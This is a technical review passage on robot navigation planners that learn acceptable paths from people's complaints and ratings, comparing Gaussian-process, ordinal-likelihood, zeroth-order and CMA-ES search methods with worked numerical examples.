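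A designer could also satisfy the condition directly by having the planner first check whether the reference is drivable and clear of obstacles. The planner would return it unchanged if it passes and correct it if it fails. Every drivable, obstacle-free path, including the best one, would then be its own correction. This would also ensure that the planner can output the best path. A planner that alters every reference may be unable to produce that path, even with the penalty removed.

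### Why a shorter path can leave a complaint

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the length term, unlike the tracking penalty, can change which path is best. With this term, the search selects a path with one more complaint over an alternative if it is shorter by more than 1/τ units of distance.

Suppose someone moves the trolley and the route via (16, 5) becomes available again. It satisfies A, B and C but is 32.29 units long, while Path 2 is 29.54 units long and draws a complaint from C. Ignoring tracking error, the scores are 32.29τ and 1 + 29.54τ. The first route is 2.75 units longer, so Path 2 has the lower score if τ is above 0.36. The robot then disturbs C even though it could have satisfied everyone. There may be a shorter route that also satisfies all three people, which would raise the threshold, but it would still be longer than the straight line, which bothers A.

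The pressure is likely to grow as rooms fill up, because avoiding more people requires longer detours. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with stationary people, the average path grew from 30 to 38 units as the number of people rose from 20 to 60, even with the version of their search that produced shorter paths. Their objective has no separate term for length, but they note that penalising control effort inside the planner can help shorten the path.

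A designer who wants length only to break ties can choose a small τ. If the longest acceptable path is 20 units longer than the shortest, a τ below 0.05 ensures that length never outweighs a whole complaint. With λ = 0.2, τ would have to be below 0.01 to ensure that length never outweighs a single rating level either. A larger τ may still be justified, since a long route uses energy and keeps people like B waiting, but choosing it needs the same ethical scrutiny as choosing λ.

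Zhou and colleagues attribute the few complaints and poor ratings that remain in their example paths to the length term. That is possible, but people's wishes may also have been incompatible, the search may have stopped before finding a better path, or the tracking penalty may have ruled one out. Repeating the runs in the same rooms with τ set to 0 would show whether the length term was responsible, provided that the search had enough queries to find the best path in both cases.

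## Fitting a probability model to mixed answers

The full objective gives each path one score, so the search needs a model that can predict the score of paths nobody has judged. Zhou and colleagues use ordinary Gaussian-process regression with no noise term. They fit it to the total score, which is the sum of the complaints, the weighted ratings and the two path penalties. As written, their formulas predict a score of 0 for any path unlike those already tried. No path can score below 0, so every unfamiliar path starts with the best possible prediction unless the program centres the scores first.

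### What regression does with a jump

Suppose one person complains when the robot drives in lane 1 or 2, but not when it drives in lane 3 or 4. The robot can also drive between lanes. A designer fits a Gaussian process to these four answers with the bell-shaped covariance from the earlier lane example. Before any data, the expected answer and its standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Position | Answer | Predicted answer | Standard deviation |
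|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lane 1.5 | not tried | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Lane 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lane 2.5 | not tried | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Lane 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Lane 3.5 | not tried | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| Lane 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

A smooth curve that falls steeply between lanes 2 and 3 has to rise above 1 before the fall and dip below 0 after it. At lane 1.5 the 95% interval runs from 1.05 to 1.29, so it contains no answer the person could give. The prediction at lane 2.5 is worse, because the real answer must be 0 or 1 and both are ten standard deviations from the predicted 0.50. The standard deviation is also smaller at lane 2.5 than at lanes 1.5 and 3.5, although the jump is the hardest place to predict. With a fixed covariance, the standard deviation depends only on where the robot has driven, not on what people answered.

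This can mislead the search. When κ is 1, the κ rule scores lane 3.5 at −0.23 and lanes 3 and 4 at 0, so it sends the robot to lane 3.5, where no improvement is possible.

*Computer emulation with non-stationary Gaussian processes* (2013) reports a similar problem with a function that jumps from 0 to 1, sampled at ten evenly spaced points. The jump distorted the standard model's fit, and the model's predicted uncertainty did not match the results of cross-validation, which leaves out one point at a time and checks the model's prediction there.

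A different covariance can help. In *GP-Recipe* (2025), a covariance derived from neural networks produced smaller oscillations at a discontinuity than the bell-shaped one. *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes* (2019) describes a covariance that can represent a jump if similarity fades faster near it. *Kriging via variably scaled kernels* (2026) built the jump's location into the covariance, which made predictions more uncertain near the jump and about as accurate overall. But the locations of people's cut points are unknown to a planner, and any Gaussian-process regression still gives some probability to answers outside the scale.

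Adding noise to the model is a simpler remedy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the prediction at lane 1.5 falls to 1.00. However, the prediction at lane 2 also falls, to 0.83, even though the person complained there. The problem is milder for a total over 25 people than for one person, because the jumps occur in different places and each is small compared with the whole range.

Regression also treats every step on the rating scale as equal. Someone might use 0 to 3 for acceptable paths and 4 for a serious failure, but the model treats the change from 0 to 1 as being as large as the change from 3 to 4. It also treats a 5 as an exact value, although the person's dissatisfaction could lie anywhere beyond the last cut point.

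### Probabilities for complaints and ratings

The alternative is to model latent discomfort as the smooth function and treat each answer as a noisy report of it. This requires a likelihood, the assumed probability of each possible answer given the latent discomfort u. For complaints, the usual choice is the probit likelihood,

P(complaint) = Φ((u − t) / σ),

with the same cut point t, noise σ and normal probability Φ as in the Fisher information calculation. Person A's discomfort on Path 1 is −1.41 and A's cut point is −2. With σ = 1, the probability of a complaint is Φ(0.59), or 72%. With σ = 0.25, it is 99%.

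The ordinal likelihood extends this to ratings. With cut points b₁ to b₅, and with b₀ and b₆ set to minus and plus infinity,

P(rating j) = Φ((bⱼ₊₁ − u) / σ) − Φ((bⱼ − u) / σ).

This is the probability that discomfort plus noise falls between the cut points on either side of rating j. Person B's cut points are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and B's discomfort on Path 1 is 5.66.

| B's rating | Probability if σ = 1 | Probability if σ = 2 |
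|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 35.7% | 31.2% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

A rating of 2 is the most likely, but a 3 is quite likely too because 5.66 is close to the cut point at 6. The cut points don't have to be evenly spaced, so the model no longer assumes that all steps are equal. (The weighted total brings that assumption back when it adds the ratings up.)

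The scale and zero point of latent discomfort are arbitrary. Doubling u, σ and all the cut points leaves every probability unchanged, and so does adding the same number to u and all the cut points. The designer therefore has to fix some of these values, for example by setting σ to 1 and one cut point to 0.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the Gaussian-process prior multiplied by the likelihoods of all the answers. These likelihoods are not Gaussian, so the exact regression formulas do not apply and the program has to approximate the posterior. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable set of latent values and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature at that point. Variational inference searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

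Suppose latent discomfort has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the cut point is 0 and σ is 1. For the same four answers about lanes 1 to 4, the Laplace approximation gives complaint probabilities of 70%, 63%, 37% and 30%, respectively, and exactly 50% at lane 2.5. Either answer remains possible in every lane, and a single answer is evidence about a lane but doesn't settle it. These probabilities would be too cautious for someone who always answers consistently, and a smaller σ would move them towards 0% and 100%.

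The program can also learn the cut points and the noise from the answers, as in *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game* (2026), which uses an ordinal Gaussian process to predict monsters' levels. This is risky with only a few dozen answers per person. If someone never gives a 4 or a 5, the program can't learn from their answers where the cut point between 4 and 5 is.

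### Ordinal labels for exoskeleton gaits

In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) fitted such a model to answers from people wearing Atalante, a robotic exoskeleton that moves its wearer's legs and is designed to help people with paraplegia walk. The researchers varied step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolled sideways and pitched forwards or backwards. These four settings had 10, 7, 5 and 5 possible values, which gives 1,750 possible gaits.

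After each gait, the wearer called it "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" meant so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat it. They could also say whether they preferred the gait to the previous one. The model describes utility, so higher values are better, unlike discomfort. It uses the ordinal likelihood for the labels and

P(gait 1 preferred to gait 2) = g((utility of gait 1 − utility of gait 2) / c)

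for the comparisons, where c is the noise level. For g, Li and colleagues use the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in both likelihoods instead of Φ. The sigmoid makes surprising answers less improbable, so one careless answer has less influence. For example, an error of three standard deviations or more in one direction has a probability of 0.13% under the normal curve and 0.43% under a sigmoid with the same spread.

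A label chosen from four options can provide up to 2 bits of information and a comparison up to 1, but only a comparison can distinguish two gaits with the same label. The researchers expected labels to be noisier, because a person must remember all the earlier gaits to label consistently but only the last two to compare them.

ROIAL stands for "region of interest active learning". The region of interest contains every gait that the model does not yet predict to be very bad. A gait stays in the region if

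mean utility + λ × standard deviation > b₁,

where b₁ separates "very bad" from "bad". (This λ is unrelated to the weight on ratings.) The human trials used λ = 0.45. If b₁ is −0.5, a gait with a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.58 and the program avoids it. If the standard deviation is 1, the gait scores −0.35 and remains available. The rule therefore tolerates some very bad gaits while the model is uncertain. That may be acceptable for discomfort, but not for injuries. A negative λ is more cautious. In simulation, λ = −0.45 reduced the number of very bad choices without making predictions in the rest of the space worse.

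The program draws 500 gaits at random, keeps those in the region, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. This favors learning the wearer's preferences in general over finding the single best gait.

Three people without disabilities each tried 30 gaits while the model learned and then 10 more that tested its predictions. The researchers did not tell them when the test began. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's label, but this is a lenient standard. A program that always predicted "neutral" would meet it unless the wearer answered "very bad", and the test left out gaits that the model predicted would be very bad.

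According to the fitted models, all three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or the least pelvis pitch, but they differed over step length and duration. Pelvis pitch mattered most to the person who had never used an exoskeleton, while the two experienced users' answers depended more on step duration and pelvis roll. With only three people, this link to experience could easily be a coincidence. Li and colleagues note that the labels were very noisy, possibly in part because of the order of the gaits.

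The group later combined this method with others in a toolbox that also accepts suggestions such as "take longer steps". It treats a suggestion as a preference for the suggested behaviour over the one just tried. In simulations reported in *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), each added type of feedback improved learning. But the simulated labels and comparisons came from the same kinds of likelihood that the toolbox assumes. The simulations therefore show that more information helps when people behave as the model assumes, which real people may not do.

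### Several answers about one latent function

Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, give a general method for combining different kinds of answer. They assume that all the answers depend on one latent function and that, once its values are known, the answers are independent. The probabilities then multiply, so their logarithms add:

log P(all answers) = log P(complaints) + log P(ratings) + ...

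Suppose someone complains about a path and also rates it 2. Their cut point for complaining is a discomfort of 5, their rating of 2 covers discomfort from 4 to 6, and σ is 1. The likelihood of the rating alone is highest at a discomfort of 5, while the likelihood of the complaint alone keeps rising as discomfort increases. The sum of the two log-likelihoods is −1.07 at 5, −0.83 at 5.6 and −1.27 at 6.5, and it peaks near 5.6.

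This calculation needs no weight like Zhou and colleagues' λ, because the noise in each likelihood determines how strongly that kind of answer affects the estimate. A designer still has to make the ethical choice of λ to decide which path is best, but the fit no longer depends on it, so the designer can change λ later without refitting.

To fit the model, Wu and colleagues use variational inference. The program maximises

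sum over answer types of the expected log-likelihood − distance from the prior,

where the expectation is over the approximate posterior and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Adding another kind of answer adds one more term to the sum.

In their experiments with people, participants picked one of two items and then rated how sure they were. Confidence depends on how far apart the items are, whichever is better, so the ordinary ordinal likelihood does not fit. The researchers instead divide the possible absolute differences between the two latent values into intervals, one for each confidence level. The probability of a level is proportional to exp(−distance), where the distance is from the actual difference to that level's interval. With cut points at 0.5 and 1, a difference of 0.7 gives probabilities of 32%, 39% and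 29% for low, medium and high confidence.

The program learns these cut points from the data. To limit overfitting, it keeps neighbouring cut points at most 2 apart and assumes that 10% of ratings are random.

The first dataset came from an earlier study of touch. Five people each felt 50 pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, said which surface in each pair was rougher and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Wu and colleagues merged the nine confidence levels into three. For each of 100 random splits, they fitted each person's model to 20 of the pairs and tested it on the other 30. Including confidence improved the predictions for four of the five people.

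The exception was participant 2, who gave a 9 in 48% of trials and at least a 7 in 84%. Merging put all of those 84% in the top level. A training set of 20 pairs would typically contain about 17 ratings from that level and three from the other two combined, which is too few to place the cut points well. The researchers suggest a calibration stage before the experiment. The same failure could easily occur with satisfaction ratings if a polite person rates nearly every path 0.

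In the second study, one of the researchers watched 472 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, chose the more natural walk each time and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. The ratings were spread more evenly, with 218 ones, 176 twos and 78 threes, and including them improved predictions again. The researchers also tried a more flexible model on the same data, which mixed two latent functions. It predicted better than a model using only comparisons but worse than one with a single shared function, and it tended to overfit when data were scarce.

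These results support sharing one latent function when the same person gives both answers. They are weaker evidence for doing so with complaints and satisfaction ratings, because a confidence rating of 9 means that a person is sure which surface is rougher, not that they like it. Only six people took part in the two studies. Repeating the random splits shows how much the result depends on which answers the program trains on, but not how much it would vary among other people.

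### When the answers come from different people

In Zhou and colleagues' room, no one gives both complaints and satisfaction ratings. A path close to both person A and person B raises A's discomfort and lowers B's, so fitting one function to all the answers would be a mistake.

Giving each person their own cut points on a shared discomfort function does not solve this. A complains about Path 1 but not Path 2, while C complains about Path 2 but not Path 1. If both were reporting the same discomfort without noise, A's answers would mean that Path 1 is worse and C's would mean that Path 2 is worse, so no cut points could fit both people's answers. This model suits cases where people rank the options alike and differ only in tolerance, such as when they judge how loud a robot's motor is.

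A safer choice is to fit one latent function per person and add up the predictions afterwards. For Path 1, with σ = 1 and known latent values, the probability of a complaint is 72% for A and 6% for C, and B's expected rating is 2.33. If λ is 0.2, the expected total is 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.2 × 2.33 = 1.25. The planner has to record who gave each answer, but it can recalculate the total if someone leaves the room or the designer changes λ.

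Learning a separate function for each person is slower, because each person has given only 30 answers after 30 paths. The model can still share some structure across people while keeping their discomfort functions separate. For example, it could assume that discomfort changes equally quickly with distance for everyone, and pull each person's cut points towards the group average until their own answers support different values. That would help with someone like participant 2, although the average may not suit them.

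*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) discusses models that merge several people's labels for the same items to estimate the correct labels. Comfort has no correct label, so when A and C disagree, neither is wrong, and the program should not average out their disagreement.

Tolasa, Gemalmaz and Patoglu (2025), in *Active Learning of Fractional-Order Viscoelastic Model Parameters for Realistic Haptic Rendering*, had a task better suited to merging. They wanted a motorised device to feel like a real piece of soft material. Each of 24 people tried 25 settings and called each one "different" from the material, "similar" or "close". The researchers fitted a separate ordinal model for every person, with the same fixed cut points (−0.5 and 0.5) and noise (0.5). They then combined the models at each setting using

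1 / combined variance = sum of (1 / person's variance) − (M − 1) / prior variance

combined mean = combined variance × sum of (person's mean / person's variance),

where M is the number of people. The subtraction prevents the program from counting the shared prior M times. Suppose the prior variance is 1, one person's model has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.25, and another's has a mean of −0.4 and a variance of 0.8. The combined mean is 0.64, much closer to the first person's, whereas a plain average would be 0.2.

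The combined model's best settings were close to those the researchers measured from the material, with an error of 4%, compared with a median error of 24% for individual models. Averaging everyone's best settings also gave larger errors than the combined model on all four parameters. This comparison did not directly test the combined model against averaging the models themselves, the method used in earlier work. In a separate session, 20 new people also tended to judge the best settings close to the material.

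For comfort, the same formula would give the most influence to the people whose reactions the model can predict most precisely, who may not be the people most bothered. If A has judged many nearby paths and C has judged few, A's wishes would dominate. A planner should keep a separate model for each person and combine them with an explicit rule, such as a weighted total or priority for the worst-off person.

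### Mapping where complaints become likely

So far the aim has been to find one good path, but a designer may want to know which paths are acceptable. Level set estimation is the problem of finding where an unknown function is below a chosen threshold. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with yes-or-no answers. Its main application is psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, where researchers look for the faintest sound or image someone can detect.

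Suppose a designer accepts a path if the probability of a complaint is at most 20%. With the cut point at 0 and σ = 1, this means that latent discomfort must be at most −0.84. If the model predicts discomfort with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

P(path is acceptable) = Φ((−0.84 − μ) / s).

In the probit example, lane 4 has a mean of −0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.79. Although the person did not complain about the lane, the probability that it is acceptable is only 42%. If the threshold were a 50% chance of a complaint, that probability would be 81%. A single absence of complaint is therefore decent evidence that the person would complain less than half the time, but weak evidence that they would rarely complain.

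The threshold also has to reflect how many people are present. If 20 people each independently have a 5% chance of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is 64%. To keep that chance below 20%, each person's probability must be about 1%.

The most useful queries for this task are near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable paths. An older rule, the straddle, picks a point whose predicted value is close to the threshold and whose uncertainty is high. It tends to choose extreme settings at the edges of the search space, because a Gaussian process is most uncertain there. Letham and colleagues instead calculate how each possible answer would change the whole map. Their formulas for this are exact given the approximate posterior, so the program can usually choose the next query in under a second.

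These global methods did best overall on two artificial problems with six and eight settings. On the eight-setting problem, the straddle did worse than spreading points evenly without regard to the answers. The researchers got similar results with a model fitted to 1,000 responses from one of them, who had to spot faint patterns on a screen. Answers near the boundary are very noisy. In a detection task, the probability of a correct answer ranges only from 50% (guessing) to 100%. A single answer at the 75% threshold has a standard deviation of 0.43, nearly as large as the full range of 0.5.

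Facts known in advance can reduce the number of questions people need to answer. Wu and colleagues studied how far a headset's cameras can be from the wearer's eyes before the wearer notices. With no displacement, people can only guess, so the probability of a correct answer must be 50%. The researchers treated such facts as extra, noisy observations of the latent function. This worked better than inventing yes-or-no answers at the same points, both on artificial functions and on one fitted to 900 responses from a vision scientist. When they imposed the facts too strictly, the model adapted slowly to real answers. A robot's designer could similarly specify that someone who wants to be left alone will not mind a path on the far side of a closed door.

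A map of acceptable paths is worth the extra questions if the robot will make many different journeys through the same room, or if its best route is often blocked. The map also lets the planner choose the shortest acceptable path instead of weighing length against complaints. For one regular trip to the cupboard, finding a single good path is enough.

However, the map is much harder to learn than a best path. A best path is a single point in a space of 40 numbers, while the boundary of the acceptable paths generally has 39 dimensions. With a few dozen queries, a designer could realistically map only two or three settings, such as passing distance and speed. If people move, that map would stay useful only if the model measures distance from each person, which requires knowing where they are.

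## Searching by small changes to the path

A robot that needs only one good path does not need a map of acceptable paths, or even a model of how people react. It can change its current path in two opposite ways, test which change draws fewer complaints, and move in that direction. Luo and colleagues build their planner on this idea, using a zeroth-order method, which estimates a slope from function values alone.

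### What happens in one iteration

The program keeps one reference trajectory x and repeats four steps:

1. The motion planner corrects x and people judge the result. The search stops if nobody complains or if it has reached its iteration limit.
2. The program draws a random direction u, a list with one number per coordinate, scaled so that the squares of the numbers add up to 1. It creates two new references, x + δu and x − δu. If one moves a waypoint to the left, the other moves it equally far to the right.
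3. The planner corrects both references and people judge both results.
4. The program estimates a slope from the two complaint counts and moves x towards the version that drew fewer complaints.

If h is the number of complaints and n is the number of coordinates that can change, then

slope estimate = n × [h(m(x + δu)) − h(m(x − δu))] / (2δ) × u

new x = x − η × (α × slope estimate + ρ × tracking slope).

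Multiplying by n compensates for testing only one direction out of n. The tracking slope comes from the same formula, with the tracking error in place of complaints, so it needs no answers from people. When the program changes the whole path, δ and α are 10, ρ is 1 and η is 0.1.

A path with 15 waypoints has 30 coordinates, of which 26 can change because the start and goal are fixed. Suppose the two test paths draw 5 and 3 complaints. The slope estimate then has length 26 × 2 / 20 = 2.6. Because η × α is 1, complaints move x by 2.6 units in total, or about 0.7 units per waypoint. The test paths shifted each waypoint about four times as far, by about 2.8 units.

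The formula ignores how many complaints the current path drew. If the current path bothers one person, one test path bothers two and the other bothers three, the program moves towards the path that bothers two, although both test paths are worse than the current one. If both test paths bother three people, complaints have no effect on the path. Zhou and colleagues object that the method can get stuck in local minima, paths that are better than their neighbours but not the best available.

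### How large the changes should be

Suppose the robot can only shift its whole path sideways. Someone stands at offset 0 and complains if the path comes within 2 units. The path is now at offset 1.

| Size of change δ | Path at 1 + δ | Path at 1 − δ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | complaint | complaint | none |
| Above 1, up to 3 | silence | complaint | path moves away |
| Above 3 | silence | silence | none |

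For a path at offset s inside the zone, the useful sizes of change run from 2 − s to 2 + s. This range shrinks as the path gets closer to the person and disappears at offset 0, where the path runs straight through the person's position. There, the person gives the same answer to a change on either side, whatever its size, so the worst intrusions are the hardest to correct. In a full-sized problem, the planner's corrections and other people's answers would usually break this tie.

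The complaint function is flat except at its jumps, so its true slope would be useless. The estimate works because its average over random directions is the slope of a smoothed function. This smoothed function is the average number of complaints over all shifts of up to δ, which here is the fraction of offsets within δ of the path that would bother the person.

| Offset of the path | Actual answer | Smoothed, δ = 1 | Smoothed, δ = 2 | Smoothed, δ = 4 |
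|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

With δ = 2 the smoothed function slopes steadily away from the person. With δ = 1 it is flat close to them, and with δ = 4 it is flat across their whole zone.

Luo and colleagues note that the smoothed function differs from the original by at most an amount proportional to δ. This bound requires a limit on how fast the function can change, but complaints change abruptly. At the edge of the zone, the answer switches between 1 and 0, while the smoothed value is 0.5 however small δ is.

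Smoothing can also make the search miss a narrow gap. Suppose a second person with the same tolerance stands at offset 5, so that only offsets between 2 and 3 satisfy both people. A path at 1.5 needs to move right by slightly more than half a unit. With δ = 4, the test path at 5.5 draws a complaint and the one at −2.5 does not, so the program moves the path left, away from the gap.

In the simulations, the setting of 10 is the length of the whole change, not the distance each waypoint moves. Spread over 26 coordinates, it shifts each one by about 2 units, which is still large next to zones with radii of 0.3 to 0.7. If someone's zone has a radius of 0.5 and the path passes 0.25 from them, useful shifts are between 0.25 and 0.75. A random sideways shift falls in that range only about a fifth of the time, ignoring the planner's corrections. Much of the difference between two test paths therefore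 comes from other people whom one of the paths happens to disturb.

The procedure also ignores some good paths it has already tested. In the one-person example with δ = 2 and η × α = 1, each iteration moves the path by 0.25, so it needs five iterations to get from 1 to 2.25, where the complaint stops. The first test path, at offset 3, already bothered nobody, but the program uses test paths only to estimate a slope. If it reaches its limit, it returns the latest path, which may not be the best one people have judged. Keeping the best path so far would fix both problems without asking people more questions.

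### Changing the whole path or only the reported part

The program has to change every waypoint if people say only that they object to the path. But if they also report which part they object to, it changes only the waypoints in that part and a random number of waypoints on either side.

Luo and colleagues tested both versions with stationary people in a 20-by-20 room with two square obstacles, running 20 trials for each number of people. A trial failed if someone still complained after 50 iterations.

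| People | Iterations, whole path | Iterations, reported part | Path length, whole path | Path length, reported part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 31.9 | 30.3 |
| 30 | 5.6 (1 failed) | 5.2 | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| 40 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 39.4 | 35.6 |
| 50 | 12.4 | 7.6 | 39.6 | 35.6 |
| 60 | 18.3 (5 failed) | 8.7 (1 failed) | 43.9 | 38.0 |

With 20 people, changing the whole path was slightly faster. In crowded rooms, changing only the reported part was clearly better, probably because it keeps the stretches nobody minds. Results varied a lot between trials, with standard deviations of 13.2 and 8.5 iterations for 60 people.

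The averages seem to leave out the failed trials. The unrounded figure of 18.33 is 275 iterations divided by the 15 successful trials, and dividing a whole number of iterations by all 20 trials could not give that figure. Counting each failure as 50 iterations raises the averages for 60 people to 26.3 for the whole path and 10.8 for the reported part.

The number of iterations also understates how much people have to do. Luo and colleagues count two queries per iteration, one for the pair of test paths and one for the updated path, but people judge three paths per iteration. Including the starting path, people judge about 56 paths in 18.3 iterations, about 27 in 8.7 iterations, and 151 in a failed trial.

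Besides changing fewer waypoints at a time, the second version gets more information from people and sets η to 0.5 instead of 0.1. If the reported part and its neighbours contain five waypoints, a difference of one complaint moves each of them by about 1.1 units, compared with 0.4 when the program changes the whole path. Some of the second version's advantage may come from these longer steps.

The stationary tests also lack a simple baseline, such as trying random paths until one bothers nobody. If people are spread evenly, a path 30 units long has about a 7.5% chance of entering any given person's zone. With 20 people, about one such path in five would draw no complaints, so guessing would take about 5 tries, compared with about 8 for the whole-path version. With 60 people, guessing would take about 100 tries, compared with 80 for the whole-path version and 33 for the reported-part version,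 counting failures. This rough calculation treats the guesses as independent, although all paths share a start and a goal. It suggests that the reported-part version does much better than guessing in a crowd, but that the whole-path version may gain little from its slope estimates.

### When people move during the search

In a second set of simulations, 50 people moved and their tolerances changed at each time step. Each time, the program started from the path it had just used and made one to four updates. To ask fewer questions, it skipped the check on the updated path, so people judged two paths per iteration.

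Luo and colleagues measure success by cumulative regret. At each moment, they count the complaints about the chosen path and subtract the fewest that any path could have drawn. They add up these differences. If the chosen paths draw 4, 2 and 3 complaints and the best possible paths would have drawn 0, 1 and 0, the cumulative regret is 8. In the simulations they assume that a path without complaints always exists, so the regret is the total number of complaints. This assumption is reasonable for 50 people, since every stationary trial of that size found such a path.

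Both versions had lower regret than a robot that kept its initial path. The researchers consider three iterations per moment a good compromise between reducing complaints and asking fewer questions. When people moved by at most 0.3 units, changing only the reported part worked better at every number of iterations tested. The advantage shrank as people moved farther, because more of the old path needed changing. Regret keeps growing as long as people keep moving, and the best known upper bound on this kind of regret grows as fast as the best path changes.

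However, this measure leaves out complaints about the test paths. With three iterations, people judge six test paths at each moment. On the same rough assumptions as before, a random path would bother about 4 of the 50 people, so six test paths could cause more than 20 complaints to improve a path that caused about 4. These extra complaints matter if the robot drives the test paths, but much less if people can judge them on a screen.

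Comparing two test paths requires people to stay in the same place while they judge both. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2008) presents a method that estimates a slope from a single value per round, so the cost function can change every round. However, the method learns slowly. Its guaranteed average regret per round halves only when the number of rounds grows 64-fold, compared with fourfold for a method that sees the whole cost function after each round. The guarantee also assumes that costs are convex (roughly bowl-shaped), and complaint functions are not.

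### Complaints that the robot stays too far away

All the simulated complaints are about a robot that comes too close. Luo and colleagues say their method cannot easily handle complaints that the robot stays too far away, for two reasons. A person whom the robot never approached cannot point to the part of the path that was too far away, so the method cannot change only that part. Random changes to the whole path can also bring the robot close in one iteration and take it far away in the next, which makes the slope hard to estimate.

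The shape of the complaint function also makes the search harder. Someone who wants to be left alone objects only when the robot enters a small part of the room, so they are easy to satisfy with many different changes to the path, but someone waiting for supplies objects to nearly every path. Suppose they are satisfied only when the robot comes within 2 units, and the path is 7 units away. A sideways shift then changes their response only if it moves the path between 5 and 9 units toward them.

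Graded ratings should help here. Person B's rating worsens by one every 2 units, so at a distance of 7 units, shifting the path by 1 unit each way is enough to produce different ratings. The path at 8 units gets a 4 and the path at 6 units gets a 3, so the program should move the path closer. The same shift produces different ratings at any distance from 1 to almost 11 units. Beyond that, both test paths get a 5 and the function is flat again. However, ratings would not make random changes to the whole path less erratic.

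Zhou and colleagues criticise the zeroth-order method for considering only complaints, but its formula would work unchanged on a weighted total of complaints and ratings. Nobody has tested the method with such a total in the Duke simulations. Zhou and colleagues introduce people who want the robot close and switch to Bayesian optimisation at the same time, so their results do not show how well the zeroth-order method would have worked with those people.

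### Ranking several candidates

Evolutionary search uses more candidates per round but needs only their ranking, so a person who gives ratings from 3 to 5 can have as much effect as one who uses the whole scale. The most common version in this literature is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws candidates at random from a normal distribution, ranks them, moves the mean towards the best ones, and stretches the distribution in directions that have worked well.

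The tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) gives default weights that, for five candidates, set the new centre to 73% of the best plus 27% of the second best. Suppose the person at offset 0 judges paths at offsets −0.5, 0.4, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.3. Only the last draws no complaint and the other four tie, so the program has to pick the second best arbitrarily. Picking 1.9 puts the new centre at 2.19, outside the person's zone, while picking −0.5 puts it at 1.54, still inside the zone.

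Ties like these are common with complaints. If one person has an independent 10% chance of complaining about each of two paths, the two answers match 82% of the time. Two ratings from 0 to 5 would match only 17% of the time if all six values were equally likely. Adding up complaints from 20 people reduces ties to 21%, so a group can often rank paths that one person's complaints can't. But as the search finds better paths and each person's chance of complaining falls to 1%, ties among the 20-person totals rise to about 70%.

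*Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES* (2026) describes a rule that detects this situation by checking whether the best candidate scores no better than the one three-quarters of the way down the ranking. The tutorial says that a program can respond to equal scores by taking larger steps, but that stopping to reconsider the objective is usually better. If all the tied paths have zero complaints, stopping is right. If they each have one complaint, the program could reconsider the objective by asking for ratings.

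Ratings can be used to rank attempts only if people use the scale consistently. Vollmer and Hemion (2018), in *A User Study on Robot Skill Learning Without a Cost Function*, asked 26 people to teach a humanoid robot to catch a ball in a cup by giving each attempt one to five stars. CMA-ES updated the movement after every ten attempts. The final movement succeeded for 16 of the 26 people, compared with 12 of 15 runs in which cameras measured the ball's distance from the cup. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show that the two methods are equally good.

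Some participants thought all ten movements in a batch looked alike and gave them the same score, so the program had no basis for choosing which way to change the path. Four others rated each attempt by whether it improved on the previous one, and all four searches settled too early on a poor movement. All 15 people who said they based their ratings on the ball's distance from the cup taught the robot successfully.

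### Asking people to compare paths directly

A follow-up experiment came close to testing the Duke method's opposite changes with people. *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, by Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, compared star ratings with a simpler procedure in which the robot changed its movement in two opposite ways and the person picked the better one. The program then used the chosen version as its new starting point instead of taking a short step towards it.

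Thirty people took part, each using one of the two methods. On average, the robot first caught the ball on attempt 19 with choices and attempt 36 with ratings. When cameras replaced the people, choices lost this advantage, and the rating method had the higher proportion of successful attempts. This suggests that the advantage came from people being better at choosing than at rating, not from a better search method.

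Comparisons can also rank a larger group of candidates. *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (Keselman, Shih and colleagues, 2023) presents SortCMA, which sorts the candidates through pairwise choices and passes the order to CMA-ES. In tests on artificial functions, the search still converged when some choices were wrong. However, sorting 11 candidates can require about 26 choices.

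The researchers used SortCMA to tune 12 settings of a navigation program in four simulated scenes with recorded pedestrians. They chose the trajectories that best matched a goal, such as waiting to cross and passing behind people. When two trajectories looked the same, they could let a formula decide. They did so nearly half the time in later rounds, so direct comparison reduces ties but does not eliminate them.

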